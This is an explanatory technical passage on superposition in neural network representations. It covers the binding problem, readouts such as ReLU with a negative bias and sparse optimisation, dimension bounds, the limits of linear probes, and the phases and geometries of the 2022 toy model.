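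In general, a search for sparse readings is unstable when there is noise. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) proved in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that it can be stable if few enough elements are active and the directions are favourably arranged. In a trained network, noise includes the residual, which is the part of the vector that the listed features don't explain. A list that leaves out important features therefore makes the readings of similar features less reliable, even if the network itself is perfectly precise.

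### The superposition catastrophe

Researchers modelling the brain encountered collisions long before anyone tried to interpret language models. If a group of neurons represents each object by a pattern of activity, representing two objects at once blends their patterns, and other pairs of objects may produce the same blend. Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem, known as the superposition catastrophe, in 1986. "Superposition" here means that several items are active together, not that features outnumber dimensions.

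One way to avoid the superposition catastrophe is to give each item its own neurons. Bowers and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, tested whether a network would learn to do this on its own. They trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to represent several words at once over the same units. The network developed units that responded to a single letter or word, and more of them when it had to hold more words at once. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the need to represent several things at once also helps explain why some neurons in the cortex are so selective.

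The experiment shows that frequent combinations can lead training to separate the items, but not that selective neurons are necessary. In 2021, Nicolas Martin trained a similar recurrent network that gave the correct output for combined inputs without developing highly selective units. This is consistent with the geometry, because linearly independent directions have no null combination, whether or not they line up with individual neurons.

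Both experiments included combined items in training, so they don't show whether a network can represent two items together after learning them only separately. In the additive model, the latent vector would be the sum of the two items' contributions, but nothing in training would have discouraged that sum from colliding with the vector for some other item.

### Which colour goes with which shape

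The binding problem arises when a latent vector records which features are present but not which ones belong to the same object. O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, illustrate it with a scene that contains a red triangle and a blue square. If some neurons represent colours and others represent shapes, the active features are "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square". A scene with a red square and a blue triangle has the same four active features, and so the same latent vector. This happens even if every feature direction is at right angles to all the others and a readout recovers every value perfectly, so the cause is not a collision between directions, although it can look like one.

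Extra dimensions do not help, because the feature values do not record which colour belongs to which shape. The same problem arises with numbers. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes an example from 1980s connectionist research in which one group of neurons represents a point's horizontal position and another its vertical position. When the neurons represent two points at once, they do not record which horizontal position goes with which vertical position.

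The network needs additional features that depend on combinations of colour and shape. A separate feature for every combination would work, but 100 colours and 100 shapes would require 10,000 of them. O'Reilly and Busby show that far fewer can be enough. With three colours and three shapes, there are 18 scenes of two objects that differ in both colour and shape. Six neurons, one for each colour and shape, give only nine distinct patterns, each shared by two scenes. A single extra neuron can distinguish the scenes in all nine pairs if it is active for exactly one scene in each pair.

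They also tested whether a network could learn such combinations. The network saw two objects on a four-by-four grid and answered questions about what they were, where they were, and how they were positioned relative to each other. It had 200 hidden units, and there were 62,400 possible inputs. After training on about a quarter of the inputs, it answered roughly 95% of questions correctly for familiar objects in new locations, and many of its hidden units responded to combinations of object, location and relation. For objects not seen in training, the error did not fall below about 15%.

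Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe the same limitation for sums of feature directions. If a network represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, the result is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. One remedy is to multiply the vectors by two different matrices before adding them:

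r = Ax + By

Here x is the animal on top and y is the animal underneath. Swapping the animals now generally changes r. If A and B are random rotations and the original feature directions are nearly at right angles, the transformed directions will also be nearly at right angles, so a readout can recover each animal's features separately. But every feature now has two directions, one for each position. The method therefore solves the binding problem but increases overlap, as Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge. Longer lists of objects would increase it further.

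### Composition and superposition

A network also faces a choice about which features to use in the first place. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, discusses it with examples of coloured shapes borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off. The network could represent the 16 coloured shapes in at least three ways:

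| Code | Neurons | What happens with a red circle and a blue square together |
|---|---|---|
| Local: one neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | The pattern is unique |
| Compositional: one neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | A red square and a blue circle give the same pattern |
| Dense: each coloured shape has its own pattern over all the neurons | 4 | The pattern may be that of a third coloured shape |

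The compositional code has the binding problem, and the dense code has the superposition catastrophe. In the dense code, if one coloured shape has the pattern 0001 and another has 0010, the two together give 0011, which may already represent something else. The same collision occurs in the fan, where two directions add up to a third.

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same resource. Composition lets a network handle new combinations of familiar features, and superposition lets it store more features than it has neurons. A set of m on/off neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n can be at most m. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the neurons can represent up to 2^m items, but a readout generally has to be nonlinear to retrieve them. In Olah's account, this is why a code cannot have the full benefits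 of both.

Sparsity allows a compromise because the network can reuse the latent vectors of rare combinations for other features. With 100 on/off features that can combine freely, a code needs at least 100 on/off neurons. If at most two features are active at once, there are only 5,051 combinations, and 13 neurons have enough patterns to distinguish them. In the fan, "wolf" has the same latent vector as "dog and forest", which works well as long as dogs and forests seldom appear in the same text.

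## Choosing how to read the features back

A better readout can often remove the interference in a reading. The table lists five kinds of readout, roughly in order of power.

| Readout | What it removes | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied linear: the inner product with the feature's own direction | Nothing | One inner product per feature | Absent features get nonzero readings |
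| Best linear: a separate readout direction and constant for each feature | As much average error as any weighted sum can | Labelled examples, or the features' averages and covariances | Active features read too low |
| Linear, then a negative bias and ReLU | Negative interference and small positive interference | Weak features | Active features disappear, or one feature appears in place of two |
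| Sparse optimisation: a search for a few values that explain the whole vector | All interference, if few enough features are active and the directions are suitable | Accurate directions and many steps per input | A wrong set of features that fits perfectly |
| Any function at all | Everything except collisions | Full knowledge of which values occur | Readings between "present" and "absent" |

Shi and colleagues use similar classes and point out that these classes are not strictly nested. For example, a linear readout can produce negative values, but a ReLU readout cannot.

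### Linear readouts

A tied reading leaves all the interference in place. A linear readout can do better by using a separate direction v_i for each feature and adding a constant. If v_i is at right angles to every other feature's direction, the reading has no interference, as in the two-feature case in the previous section.

A linear readout can recover every feature exactly only if the feature directions are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. With d features in m dimensions, the table of inner products v_i · w_j between feature directions and readout vectors would need ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a table has rank d (d independent rows), but inner products of vectors in m dimensions form a table of rank at most m. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance σ², and there is no residual, the total squared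 error of any linear readout is therefore at least σ²(d − m), as Shi and colleagues show.

For the pentagon of unit directions, this minimum is 3σ², while the tied readout has an error of 7.5σ². The best linear readout is the tied readout multiplied by 0.4. The tied readout has an R² of −0.5 for each feature, which is worse than always guessing the average, and the scaling raises it to 0.4. But multiplying by 0.4 shrinks the signal and the interference equally, so a feature at value 1 contributes only 0.4 to its own reading.

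Under the same assumptions, the best linear readout has R² values of 0.82, 0.68 and 0.50 for the dog, French and question directions. These values equal the alternative shares of a dimension that Scherlis and colleagues proposed, so each share is the proportion of a feature's variance that a linear readout can recover.

Researchers usually find the best linear readout, called a linear probe, by regression on inputs whose feature values they know. The regression takes account of which features occurred together in those inputs, so the probe may do worse on new combinations.

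### Two features on one line

Shi and colleagues compare readouts in the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Their directions are 1 and −1, so h = f_1 − f_2. Each feature is independently active (1) with probability p and otherwise 0. Each cell below gives the reading for feature 1, then feature 2.

| Active features | h | Tied linear | Best linear, p = 0.01 | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
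| neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0, 0 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 1, −1 | 0.51, −0.49 | 1, 0 |
| feature 2 | −1 | −1, 1 | −0.49, 0.51 | 0, 1 |
| both | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

The best linear reading for feature 1 is p + h/2. Half the variance of h comes from feature 2, and a linear readout cannot separate the two halves. Its R² is therefore 1/2 for every p, so making the features sparser does not help. The total squared error is p(1 − p), the same as for storing feature 1 perfectly and always guessing p for feature 2. This fits a result from Elhage and colleagues that linear models never gain from representing more features than they have dimensions.

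The ReLU readout uses ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2. It makes an error only when both features are active, which has probability p². It then reads both as 0, so the average total squared error is 2p². Storing only feature 1 and reading feature 2 as 0 has an average error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. Reading the dropped feature as p instead of 0 lowers the threshold for sharing to 1/3.

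The ReLU readout has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p) for each feature, which is 0.99 at p = 0.01. Unlike the linear readout, it improves as the features get sparser.

ReLU makes fewer errors, but they are harder to notice. A tied reading of −1 is impossible for an on/off feature, so it is a clear sign of interference. When both features are active, the ReLU readings are the same as for an ordinary input with neither active. If the features have graded values of 0.9 and 0.4, h is 0.5 and the output looks like one feature of medium strength.

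### A negative bias as a noise filter

ReLU alone removes the interference if all the overlaps are negative and only one feature is active. The opposite pair and the triangle have only negative overlaps. The pentagon also has positive overlaps, because each direction overlaps its two neighbours by 0.309. If one feature has the value 1, each neighbour gets a false reading of 0.309, which ReLU does not remove.

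Adding a negative constant before the ReLU, known as a negative bias, does remove it. The feature directions then have to be longer to make up for the reduction in the true reading. If the squared length is L and the bias is b, a single feature at 1 gets the reading L + b, and its neighbours get 0.309L + b. Setting these to 1 and 0 gives

L = 1/(1 − 0.309) = 1.447 and b = −0.447

Elhage and colleagues say the pentagons in their trained networks have directions longer than 1 because of this kind of compensation. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) also includes a regular pentagon with a negative bias among the toy model's critical points, which are weight settings where the error has zero slope.

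With these values, the overlap is 0.447 between neighbours and −1.171 between the other pairs. The readout gives:

| True values | Readings above zero |
|---|---|
| feature 1 at 1 | feature 1 at 1 |
| feature 1 at 0.5 | feature 1 at 0.28 |
| feature 1 at 0.3 | none |
| features 1 and 2 at 1 | features 1 and 2 at 1.447 |
| features 1 and 3 at 1 | feature 2 at 0.447 |

The bias filters out weak features along with the interference. A feature that is active alone at a value below 0.31 disappears, and values between 0.31 and 1 come out too low.

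The last row shows a more serious error. The reading for feature 1 is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which ReLU turns into 0, and feature 3 has the same reading. Feature 2 is absent, but it is a neighbour of both, so its reading is 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447. The readout therefore misses two strong features and reports a weak one that isn't there. This happens for half of the ten possible pairs.

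These errors have little effect on the average error when features are rarely active together. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, the total squared error is about 0.0013, compared with about 0.010 for unit directions with ReLU and no bias, and 0.030 for the best linear readout. The advantage is smaller for graded values. For a single active feature whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 0.032 with the bias and 0.064 without it.

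A negative bias is even more useful when there are many features. Suppose 10,000 features have random unit directions in 1,000 dimensions, and ten of them are active at value 1. The interference in each reading is typically about 0.1, but the squares of the 9,990 false readings add up to about 100, while those of the ten true values add up to 10. A bias of −0.5 removes almost all the false readings. If the interference is roughly normally distributed, only about three inputs in a thousand still have any.

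### Sparse optimisation

A ReLU readout calculates each reading separately, so it can't take into account that one feature's apparent activity is really caused by another. Sparse optimisation looks for a single set of values that explains the whole latent vector. The classic method is basis pursuit:

1. Consider every set of values g_1 to g_d that reproduces the latent vector exactly.
2. For each set, add up the sizes of the values, ignoring their signs.
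3. Choose the set with the smallest total.

The aim is to find a reading with few active features. Minimising the number of active features directly can require searching through enormously many combinations. Standard software can efficiently minimise the sum of the features' absolute values instead, because this is a linear program, and under suitable conditions the answer is the same.

With five directions in four dimensions, basis pursuit can succeed where ReLU fails. Suppose the directions are unit vectors spread evenly, so that every pair has an overlap of −0.25 and all five add up to zero. If feature 1 has the value 1, feature 2 has the value 0.2 and the others are absent, the tied reading for feature 2 without a bias is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, which ReLU sets to zero.

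Adding the same amount t to every value leaves the latent vector unchanged, so every candidate in step 1 has the form (1 + t, 0.2 + t, t, t, t). Its total size is

|1 + t| + |0.2 + t| + 3|t|

This is smallest at t = 0, where it equals 1.2. Basis pursuit therefore recovers both values exactly.

If there is noise, an exact match is no longer desirable. The usual alternative minimises half the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty λ times the total size of the values. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use iterative algorithms for this. The simplest starts with all values at zero and repeats the update

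g ← shrink(g + η Wᵀ(h − Wg))

Here h − Wg is the part of the latent vector that the current values do not explain, and η is the step size. The function "shrink" moves each value towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.

If values cannot be negative, shrinking is the same as adding a negative bias and applying ReLU. The first update is therefore a ReLU readout, apart from the factor η, and later updates correct it. With η = 0.8 and a negligible penalty, the example gives:

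| Update | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.912 | 0.112 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.165 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.186 | 0 |
| limit | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Feature 2 appears in the second update because most of the interference from feature 1 is gone by then.

Basis pursuit fails when a wrong set of values gives the same latent vector as the true set but has a smaller total. With the dog, French and question directions, "French" alone gives the latent vector (0, 1), and basis pursuit reads it correctly, without the false 0.8 for "question" in the tied reading. But "dog" and "French" together give (1, 1). The true values have a total of 2, while "question" at 1.25 and "dog" at 0.25 give the same latent vector with a total of 1.5. Basis pursuit therefore returns the wrong values, and the error can't be detected from the fit, which is perfect. Limiting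 each value to 1 doesn't fix this, because "question" at 1, "dog" at 0.4 and "French" at 0.2 also give (1, 1), with a total of 1.6.

Matching pursuit is a greedy alternative that repeatedly selects the feature with the largest reading and subtracts its contribution from the latent vector. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) built both matching pursuit and iterative thresholding into sparse autoencoders and measured how much a model's prediction loss rose when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original latent vector. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the loss rose by 0.041 with matching pursuit, 0.100 with a single pass, and between 0.098 and 0.132 with iterative thresholding. For the image model CLIP, both iterative methods were clearly better than a single pass.

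Vompa attributes the difference to the distribution of values. The language model had a few extremely large values, which matching pursuit can subtract first. But each autoencoder also learned its own directions, so the results don't isolate the effect of the readout.

### Any function at all

For a given distribution of feature values, the readout with the lowest mean squared error gives each feature's average value over all inputs that share the same latent vector. The remaining error comes from collisions, or from noise if there is any.

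In the opposite pair, this readout differs from ReLU only at h = 0, where both features have the reading

p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.01 this is 0.0001, so ReLU is already almost optimal. At p = 0.3 it is 0.16, and R² rises from 0.57 with ReLU to 0.64 with the optimal readout. With the optimal readout, sharing the dimension is better than dropping a feature for every p except 1/2, where the two are equal.

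A reading of 0.16 for an on/off feature also shows that the latent vector is ambiguous, which the ReLU readout would not show. But calculating such a reading requires knowing how often each combination of features occurs, and nobody has that information for thousands of features. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five active features out of 10,000.

### How many dimensions each readout needs

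The more features are active at once, the more dimensions a readout needs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions are enough for a single linear readout if the feature and readout directions can be chosen freely. They assume that at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and require every reading to be within ε of the true value for every such input. For a fixed ε, they prove that on the order of k² log d dimensions are sufficient, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k) are necessary if k is small enough relative to d.

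The proof of sufficiency uses a tied readout. If all overlaps are smaller than ε/k, then k active features cause a total interference of less than ε. Random directions have overlaps this small in about 4k² ln(d)/ε² dimensions, because the number of dimensions needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted overlap.

The proof of necessity has to cover readouts with their own directions, so it is not enough to show that some feature directions overlap. It considers the table of inner products v_i · w_j, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1:

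1. The table has rank at most m. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k.
2. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that such pairs are numerous. Some feature i must receive interference above ε/k from at least 2k others.
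3. At least k of those 2k contributions have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features active at value 1 gives feature i a false reading above ε.

The same paper shows that large overlaps between features do not rule out accurate linear readings. Suppose all the unit feature directions share a component that gives every pair an overlap of 0.9. A readout can ignore the shared component and use what remains, which has length √0.1. It then has to multiply the result by about 3.2, which also multiplies any noise.

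Sparse optimisation needs far fewer dimensions. A classical result by Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho, from the field of compressed sensing, states that the order of k log(d/k) dimensions is enough for basis pursuit to recover every combination of up to k active features exactly. It assumes no noise and suitable directions. The usual requirement is the restricted isometry property, which means that the latent vector of any 2k or fewer features has nearly the same length as the list of their values. The argument runs roughly as follows:

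1. Suppose basis pursuit returns the wrong values. Their difference from the true values is a null combination, so its latent vector is zero.
2. The wrong values have a total size no greater than the true ones. The weights of the null combination outside the k truly active features therefore add up to no more than the weights inside, ignoring signs.
3. The null combination is thus concentrated on a few features. By the restricted isometry property, the 2k most important ones produce a latent vector of substantial length, and the remaining weights are too small to cancel it. This contradicts step 1.
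4. For random directions, the chance that a given group of 2k features violates the property falls exponentially with m. The logarithm of the number of groups is of the order of k log(d/k), so that many dimensions are enough to make a violation in any group unlikely.

A linear readout also needs fewer dimensions if it may fail on rare combinations. Vompa considers a fixed set of k active features and random directions chosen independently of that set. Without noise, all the readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if m is at least

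2k ln(2d/δ)/ε²

This is proportional to k rather than k² because overlaps with random signs partly cancel. The total interference from k features is typically about √(k/m), but in the worst case their contributions all have the same sign. Vompa simulated 40,000 inputs for each of many combinations of d, m and k, and found that a normal approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

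For a million features and ε = 0.5, the formulas give these approximate numbers of dimensions:

| Features active at once | One linear readout, every combination | One linear readout, 99% chance for a given combination | Sparse optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 1,500 | 230 |
| 20 | 88,000 | 3,100 | 430 |
| 50 | 553,000 | 7,600 | 990 |

The two linear columns may overestimate the dimensions needed, because they come from proofs that a given number is sufficient. The last column uses 2k ln(d/k), the point at which recovery began to succeed in simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. In their example with a million features and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model layer with 4,096 dimensions would lie between the two. Both figures are rough because they set the unknown constants in the formulas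 to 1. Using the 2k ln(d/k) threshold from the simulations, nonlinear recovery would need about 1,800 dimensions instead of 920.

These results don't automatically apply to a trained network, because its directions are not random. Features that often occur together may have directions that overlap more than random directions would, and then their contributions don't cancel as they do in Vompa's argument.

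### Worst cases and averages

Garg and colleagues also prove that a bias and an activation function such as ReLU add little to the capacity of a linear readout. Each feature is either on or off, and the output must be positive exactly when the feature is active, for every combination of up to k active features. An activation function that never decreases cannot reverse the order of two readings, so if the output separates inputs with the feature from those without it, some threshold on the linear reading must too. Nearly the same proof as before then shows that the number of dimensions must still grow almost as fast as k².

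The theorem is consistent with the opposite pair, where ReLU raised R² from 0.5 to 0.99, because the theorem is about every permitted combination of features, while R² is an average. ReLU doesn't change whether the opposite pair passes the theorem's test. If both features may be active together, the pair fails with any readout, because "both" and "neither" have the same latent vector. If at most one may be active, the pair passes without ReLU, since h is above 0.5 exactly when feature 1 is active.

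R² weights each input by how often it occurs, and it measures errors in the value rather than only whether a threshold works. At p = 0.01, exactly one of the two features is active on about 2% of inputs, and both are active on 0.01%. ReLU corrects the linear readout's large errors when one feature is active but doesn't help when both are. That failure matters most if an adversary can choose the inputs.

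### What a failed linear probe shows

A linear probe can fail to recover a feature that another readout can recover. In the opposite pair, a probe that predicts the value of feature 1 never gets an R² above 0.5, however sparse the features are. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low probe score as evidence that a feature is absent. The result also depends on what the score measures. With a threshold of 0.5 on h, the probe correctly classifies feature 1 as active or inactive for all but one input in 10,000.

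A probe can also work well on the examples used to fit it and then fail on new combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data by withholding some combinations during training. For example, if feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 in training, a probe can predict feature 1 partly from the direction of feature 2. This prediction becomes unreliable when feature 1 occurs with feature 3 instead. On withheld combinations with up to 500 features, linear probes had an accuracy of about 0.83. Sparse optimisation reached 0.92 with directions learned from the data and about 0.97 with the true directions, so the latent vectors contained most of the information that the probes missed.

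The difference was much smaller in a real language model. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse optimisation with learned directions had an average accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for linear probes. These tasks did not test new combinations, and the true directions were unknown. The results suggest that linear probes are good enough for many ordinary classification tasks, but provide little evidence about rare combinations.

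A network may also be able to use a feature that a linear probe misses. A single layer can do little more than apply a linear readout and an activation function, but several layers could carry out successive steps of sparse optimisation. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do this, but notes that it is unknown to what extent trained language models do.

A nonlinear readout may recover a feature that a linear one misses, so it is worth trying one, and testing it on combinations of features that were not used to fit it, before concluding that the feature is absent. But a very flexible readout may also compute a property that the network never represented as a feature. For example, if a layer stores "mentions a dog" and "is in French", a nonlinear readout can learn to detect French texts about dogs even if the network has no feature for them.

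## Predicting which features training will store, share or drop

Training fixes the directions that a readout uses, and it may give some features no direction at all. To study what determines which features get one, Elhage and colleagues built a model small enough to inspect completely.

### The 2022 toy model

The model compresses a list f of d feature values (x in the original paper) into m numbers and then reconstructs the list:

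1. Each feature is independently zero with probability 1 − p. Otherwise its value is drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1.
2. The latent vector is h = Wf, where the columns of W are the feature directions.
3. The readings are ReLU(Wᵀh + b), or ReLU(WᵀWf + b) in full. This is a tied readout with one trainable constant per feature.
4. The loss is the average over inputs of the squared error of each reading, multiplied by that feature's importance I_i and added up over the features.

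Gradient descent adjusts W and b. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, which leaves out the ReLU.

*Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explanatory post, justifies the tied readout by noting that Wᵀ would recover the values exactly if the directions had length 1 and were all at right angles. Because the weights are tied, WᵀW and b also describe the whole trained model. A feature with its own dimension has a diagonal entry near 1 in WᵀW and zeros in the rest of its row. A feature that shares a dimension also has nonzero entries off the diagonal, and a dropped feature has a row of zeros. The constant b_i lets the model output a dropped feature's average value, and it can filter noise from a stored feature.

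One experiment compared a linear model and a ReLU model, each with 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 70% as important as the one before. The linear model always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active, but stored more than five as the features became sparser. Less important features shared dimensions first, often as pairs with opposite directions, and the most important ones did so as sparsity increased further. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

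Elhage and colleagues trained small models to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the models stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was active with probability 0.2, the four most important formed two opposite pairs, and at 0.1 all five formed a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the paper's basic results.

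### Feature benefit against interference

Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the constants b take care of the averages. The linear model's loss, divided by that variance, is then

the sum of I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² over all features i, plus the sum of I_i (w_i · w_j)² over all ordered pairs of different features

where |w_i| is the length of w_i. Storing more features reduces the first part, which Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit. The second part is the interference.

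A linear model never gains from sharing dimensions. If row i of WᵀW is multiplied by √I_i, the loss is the sum of squared differences between the resulting matrix and a diagonal matrix with entries √I_i. Because WᵀW has rank at most m, the Eckart–Young theorem on low-rank approximation implies that the loss is at least the sum of the d − m smallest importances. Giving each of the m most important features its own dimension reaches this minimum. In the experiment with 20 features, the top five have 83% of the total importance, so the best linear model has 17% of the loss of a model that stores nothing.

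To see what ReLU changes, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features:

L = (1 − p)^d L_0 + p(1 − p)^(d−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(d−2) L_2 + ...

L_0 is the error on an input with no active features, which is zero unless some b_i is positive. L_1 adds up the errors for each feature active alone. With b = 0, it is one third of

the sum of I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² over all features i, plus the sum of I_j ReLU(w_i · w_j)² over all ordered pairs of different features

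The factor of one third is the mean square of a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ReLU loss has the same two parts as the linear loss, but ReLU removes every negative overlap from the interference. When three equally important features form a triangle, each pair overlaps by −0.5. These overlaps add 1.5 to the linear model's interference and nothing to the ReLU model's.

Negative interference is only free when one feature is active. With two, it lowers the reading of a feature that is really there. Sparsity makes this rare, as the probabilities for five features show:

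| p | No active features | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

With many features, sparsity alone does not keep features from being active together. If each of 400 features is active 1% of the time, an average of four are active per input, and only 7% of inputs have exactly one. But Elhage and colleagues found that a feature often overlaps with only a few others. If the features form opposite pairs, with each pair at right angles to the others, only a feature's partner can disturb its reading, and the two are rarely active together.

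### Three outcomes with sharp boundaries

Training can drop a feature, store it in a shared dimension or give it a dimension of its own. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the whole model by the number of features it stores, r. If r is at most the number of dimensions, m, all the stored features can be at right angles. If r is between m and the total number of features, d, some features share dimensions and the model drops others. If r equals d, the model stores every feature.

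To find the boundaries between the outcomes, Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features in one dimension. The first feature had importance 1. They varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10, and p from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They also compared the losses of three natural solutions. Without a constant b, these are:

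| Weights of the two features | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | The second feature is missing | Ip/3 |
| 0 and 1 | The first feature is missing | p/3 |
| 1 and −1 | Both share the dimension | (1 + I)p²/6 |

When both features of the opposite pair are active, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values, so each reading has a mean squared error of 1/6.

At p = 0.5, sharing has the lowest loss of the three solutions if I is between 1/3 and 3. Dropping the second feature is best below that range, and dropping the first is best above it. At p = 0.01, the range for sharing extends from about 1/200 to 200. Two loss curves cross at each boundary, so a small change in importance or sparsity there makes the best weights jump between solutions. Elhage and colleagues saw similar jumps in the trained models, and again with three features in two dimensions.

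Comparing a few candidate solutions can miss a better one, as Tom McGrath of DeepMind showed in a comment published with the paper. He calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without b and found a fourth solution, in which both weights have the same sign and a magnitude of about 0.71. The readout then gives the average of the two features' values for each feature. This "confused feature" regime, as McGrath called it, occurs when both features are important and often active, even if they are independent.

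If the two features are equally important, the confused solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4 and the opposite pair has a loss of p²/3, so the confused solution is better when p is above 4/7. This result may depend on leaving out b, because a model with a trainable b could drop one feature and always output its average, with the same loss as the confused solution.

McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes change gradually rather than suddenly as sparsity changes, which explains a blurred area in the diagram of trained models near the point where the three regions meet.

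### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

In a larger experiment with 400 features of equal importance and frequency in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions. As they made the features sparser, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1 and near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity instead of falling steadily. At 1/2, the model stores about 60 features and drops about 340. The theory can predict roughly how many features the model stores but not which ones, because only the random starting weights distinguish them.

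The shares of individual features clustered at a few fractions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of each feature | Positive overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | No |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | No |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | Yes |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Yes |

The last column suggests why opposite pairs are so common. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can have no positive overlaps with each other. To prove this, we can pick one direction and remove its component from all the others. This reduces at most one of them to zero, the exact opposite of the direction we picked. The rest now lie in m − 1 dimensions and still have no positive overlaps, because the removal subtracts from each overlap a product of two numbers that are both zero or negative, and such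 a product is never negative. Each dimension therefore adds at most two directions. Opposite pairs reach this limit, so they store as many features as possible with no loss when only one is active.

Storing more than 2m features requires positive overlaps, which become worthwhile when the features are sparse enough. Suppose five equally important features share two dimensions and one of them is active. Storing four features as two opposite pairs and dropping the fifth gives an average squared error of 0.067. Storing all five as a pentagon of unit directions is hardly better, but the longer directions and negative b from the previous section reduce the pentagon's error to about half that of the pairs. The pentagon does worse when two features are active, because all ten possible combinations cause errors, while only two of the ten activate both members of an opposite pair.

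Larger arrangements often consist of smaller ones at right angles to each other. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in two dimensions and an opposite pair in the third. Each feature in the triangle then gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2, instead of all five getting 3/5.

Unequal features distort these shapes. Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon at p = 0.05 and changed how often one feature was active. The other directions moved away from it when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the rare feature was no longer represented.

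The exact shapes are probably the least general result. Elhage and colleagues suspect the shapes are partly specific to this model. Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later found that clean shapes are more common when more features must fit in the same space and when training lasts longer.

Results from compressed sensing also limit how many features the model could store. If the number of active features grows in proportion to d, recovery needs on the order of d × p × log(1/p) dimensions. At p = 0.01, this allows about 22 features per dimension if the unknown constant factor is 1. The toy model should store fewer, because its readout is much weaker than the methods in that theory.

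### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues studied a different task whose best solution they could calculate exactly. The target is a single number, the sum of v_i x_i² over all features, where x_i is a feature's value and v_i is its importance. The model has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the model outputs the total of these squares plus a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

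The expected loss is

(κ − 1) × the sum of (|w_i|² − v_i)² over all features, plus 2 × the sum of (w_i · w_j)² over all ordered pairs of different features

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average squared value. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. The second part of the loss comes from products of two features, which appear in the model's output but not in the target. High kurtosis makes this interference less important relative to the first part of the loss.

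Let C_i be feature i's share of a dimension. With the best choice of lengths, a small increase in C_i reduces the loss at the rate

2 × [(κ − 1) v_i / ((κ − 3) C_i + 2)]²

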